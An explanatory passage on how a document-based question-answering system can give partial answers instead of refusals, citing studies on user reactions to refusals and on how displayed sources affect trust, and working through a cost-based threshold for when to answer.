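*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of safety refusals with 480 participants, found that people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. People may also react better to a partial answer than to a refusal when the documents don't contain the full answer, but the study didn't test this.

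Showing the passages can also mislead readers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. A partial reply therefore needs to state what is missing as clearly as what the system found. If the reply shows the invoice and then adds a guess at the name, readers may think the invoice supports the guess.

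A good partial reply also raises the cut-off for answering. If the colleague who takes over can start from the invoice and the letter, the penalty for passing the question on might fall from 5 to 3. The system should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 92.5%, so it should give fewer doubtful answers than a system that can only say "I don't know".
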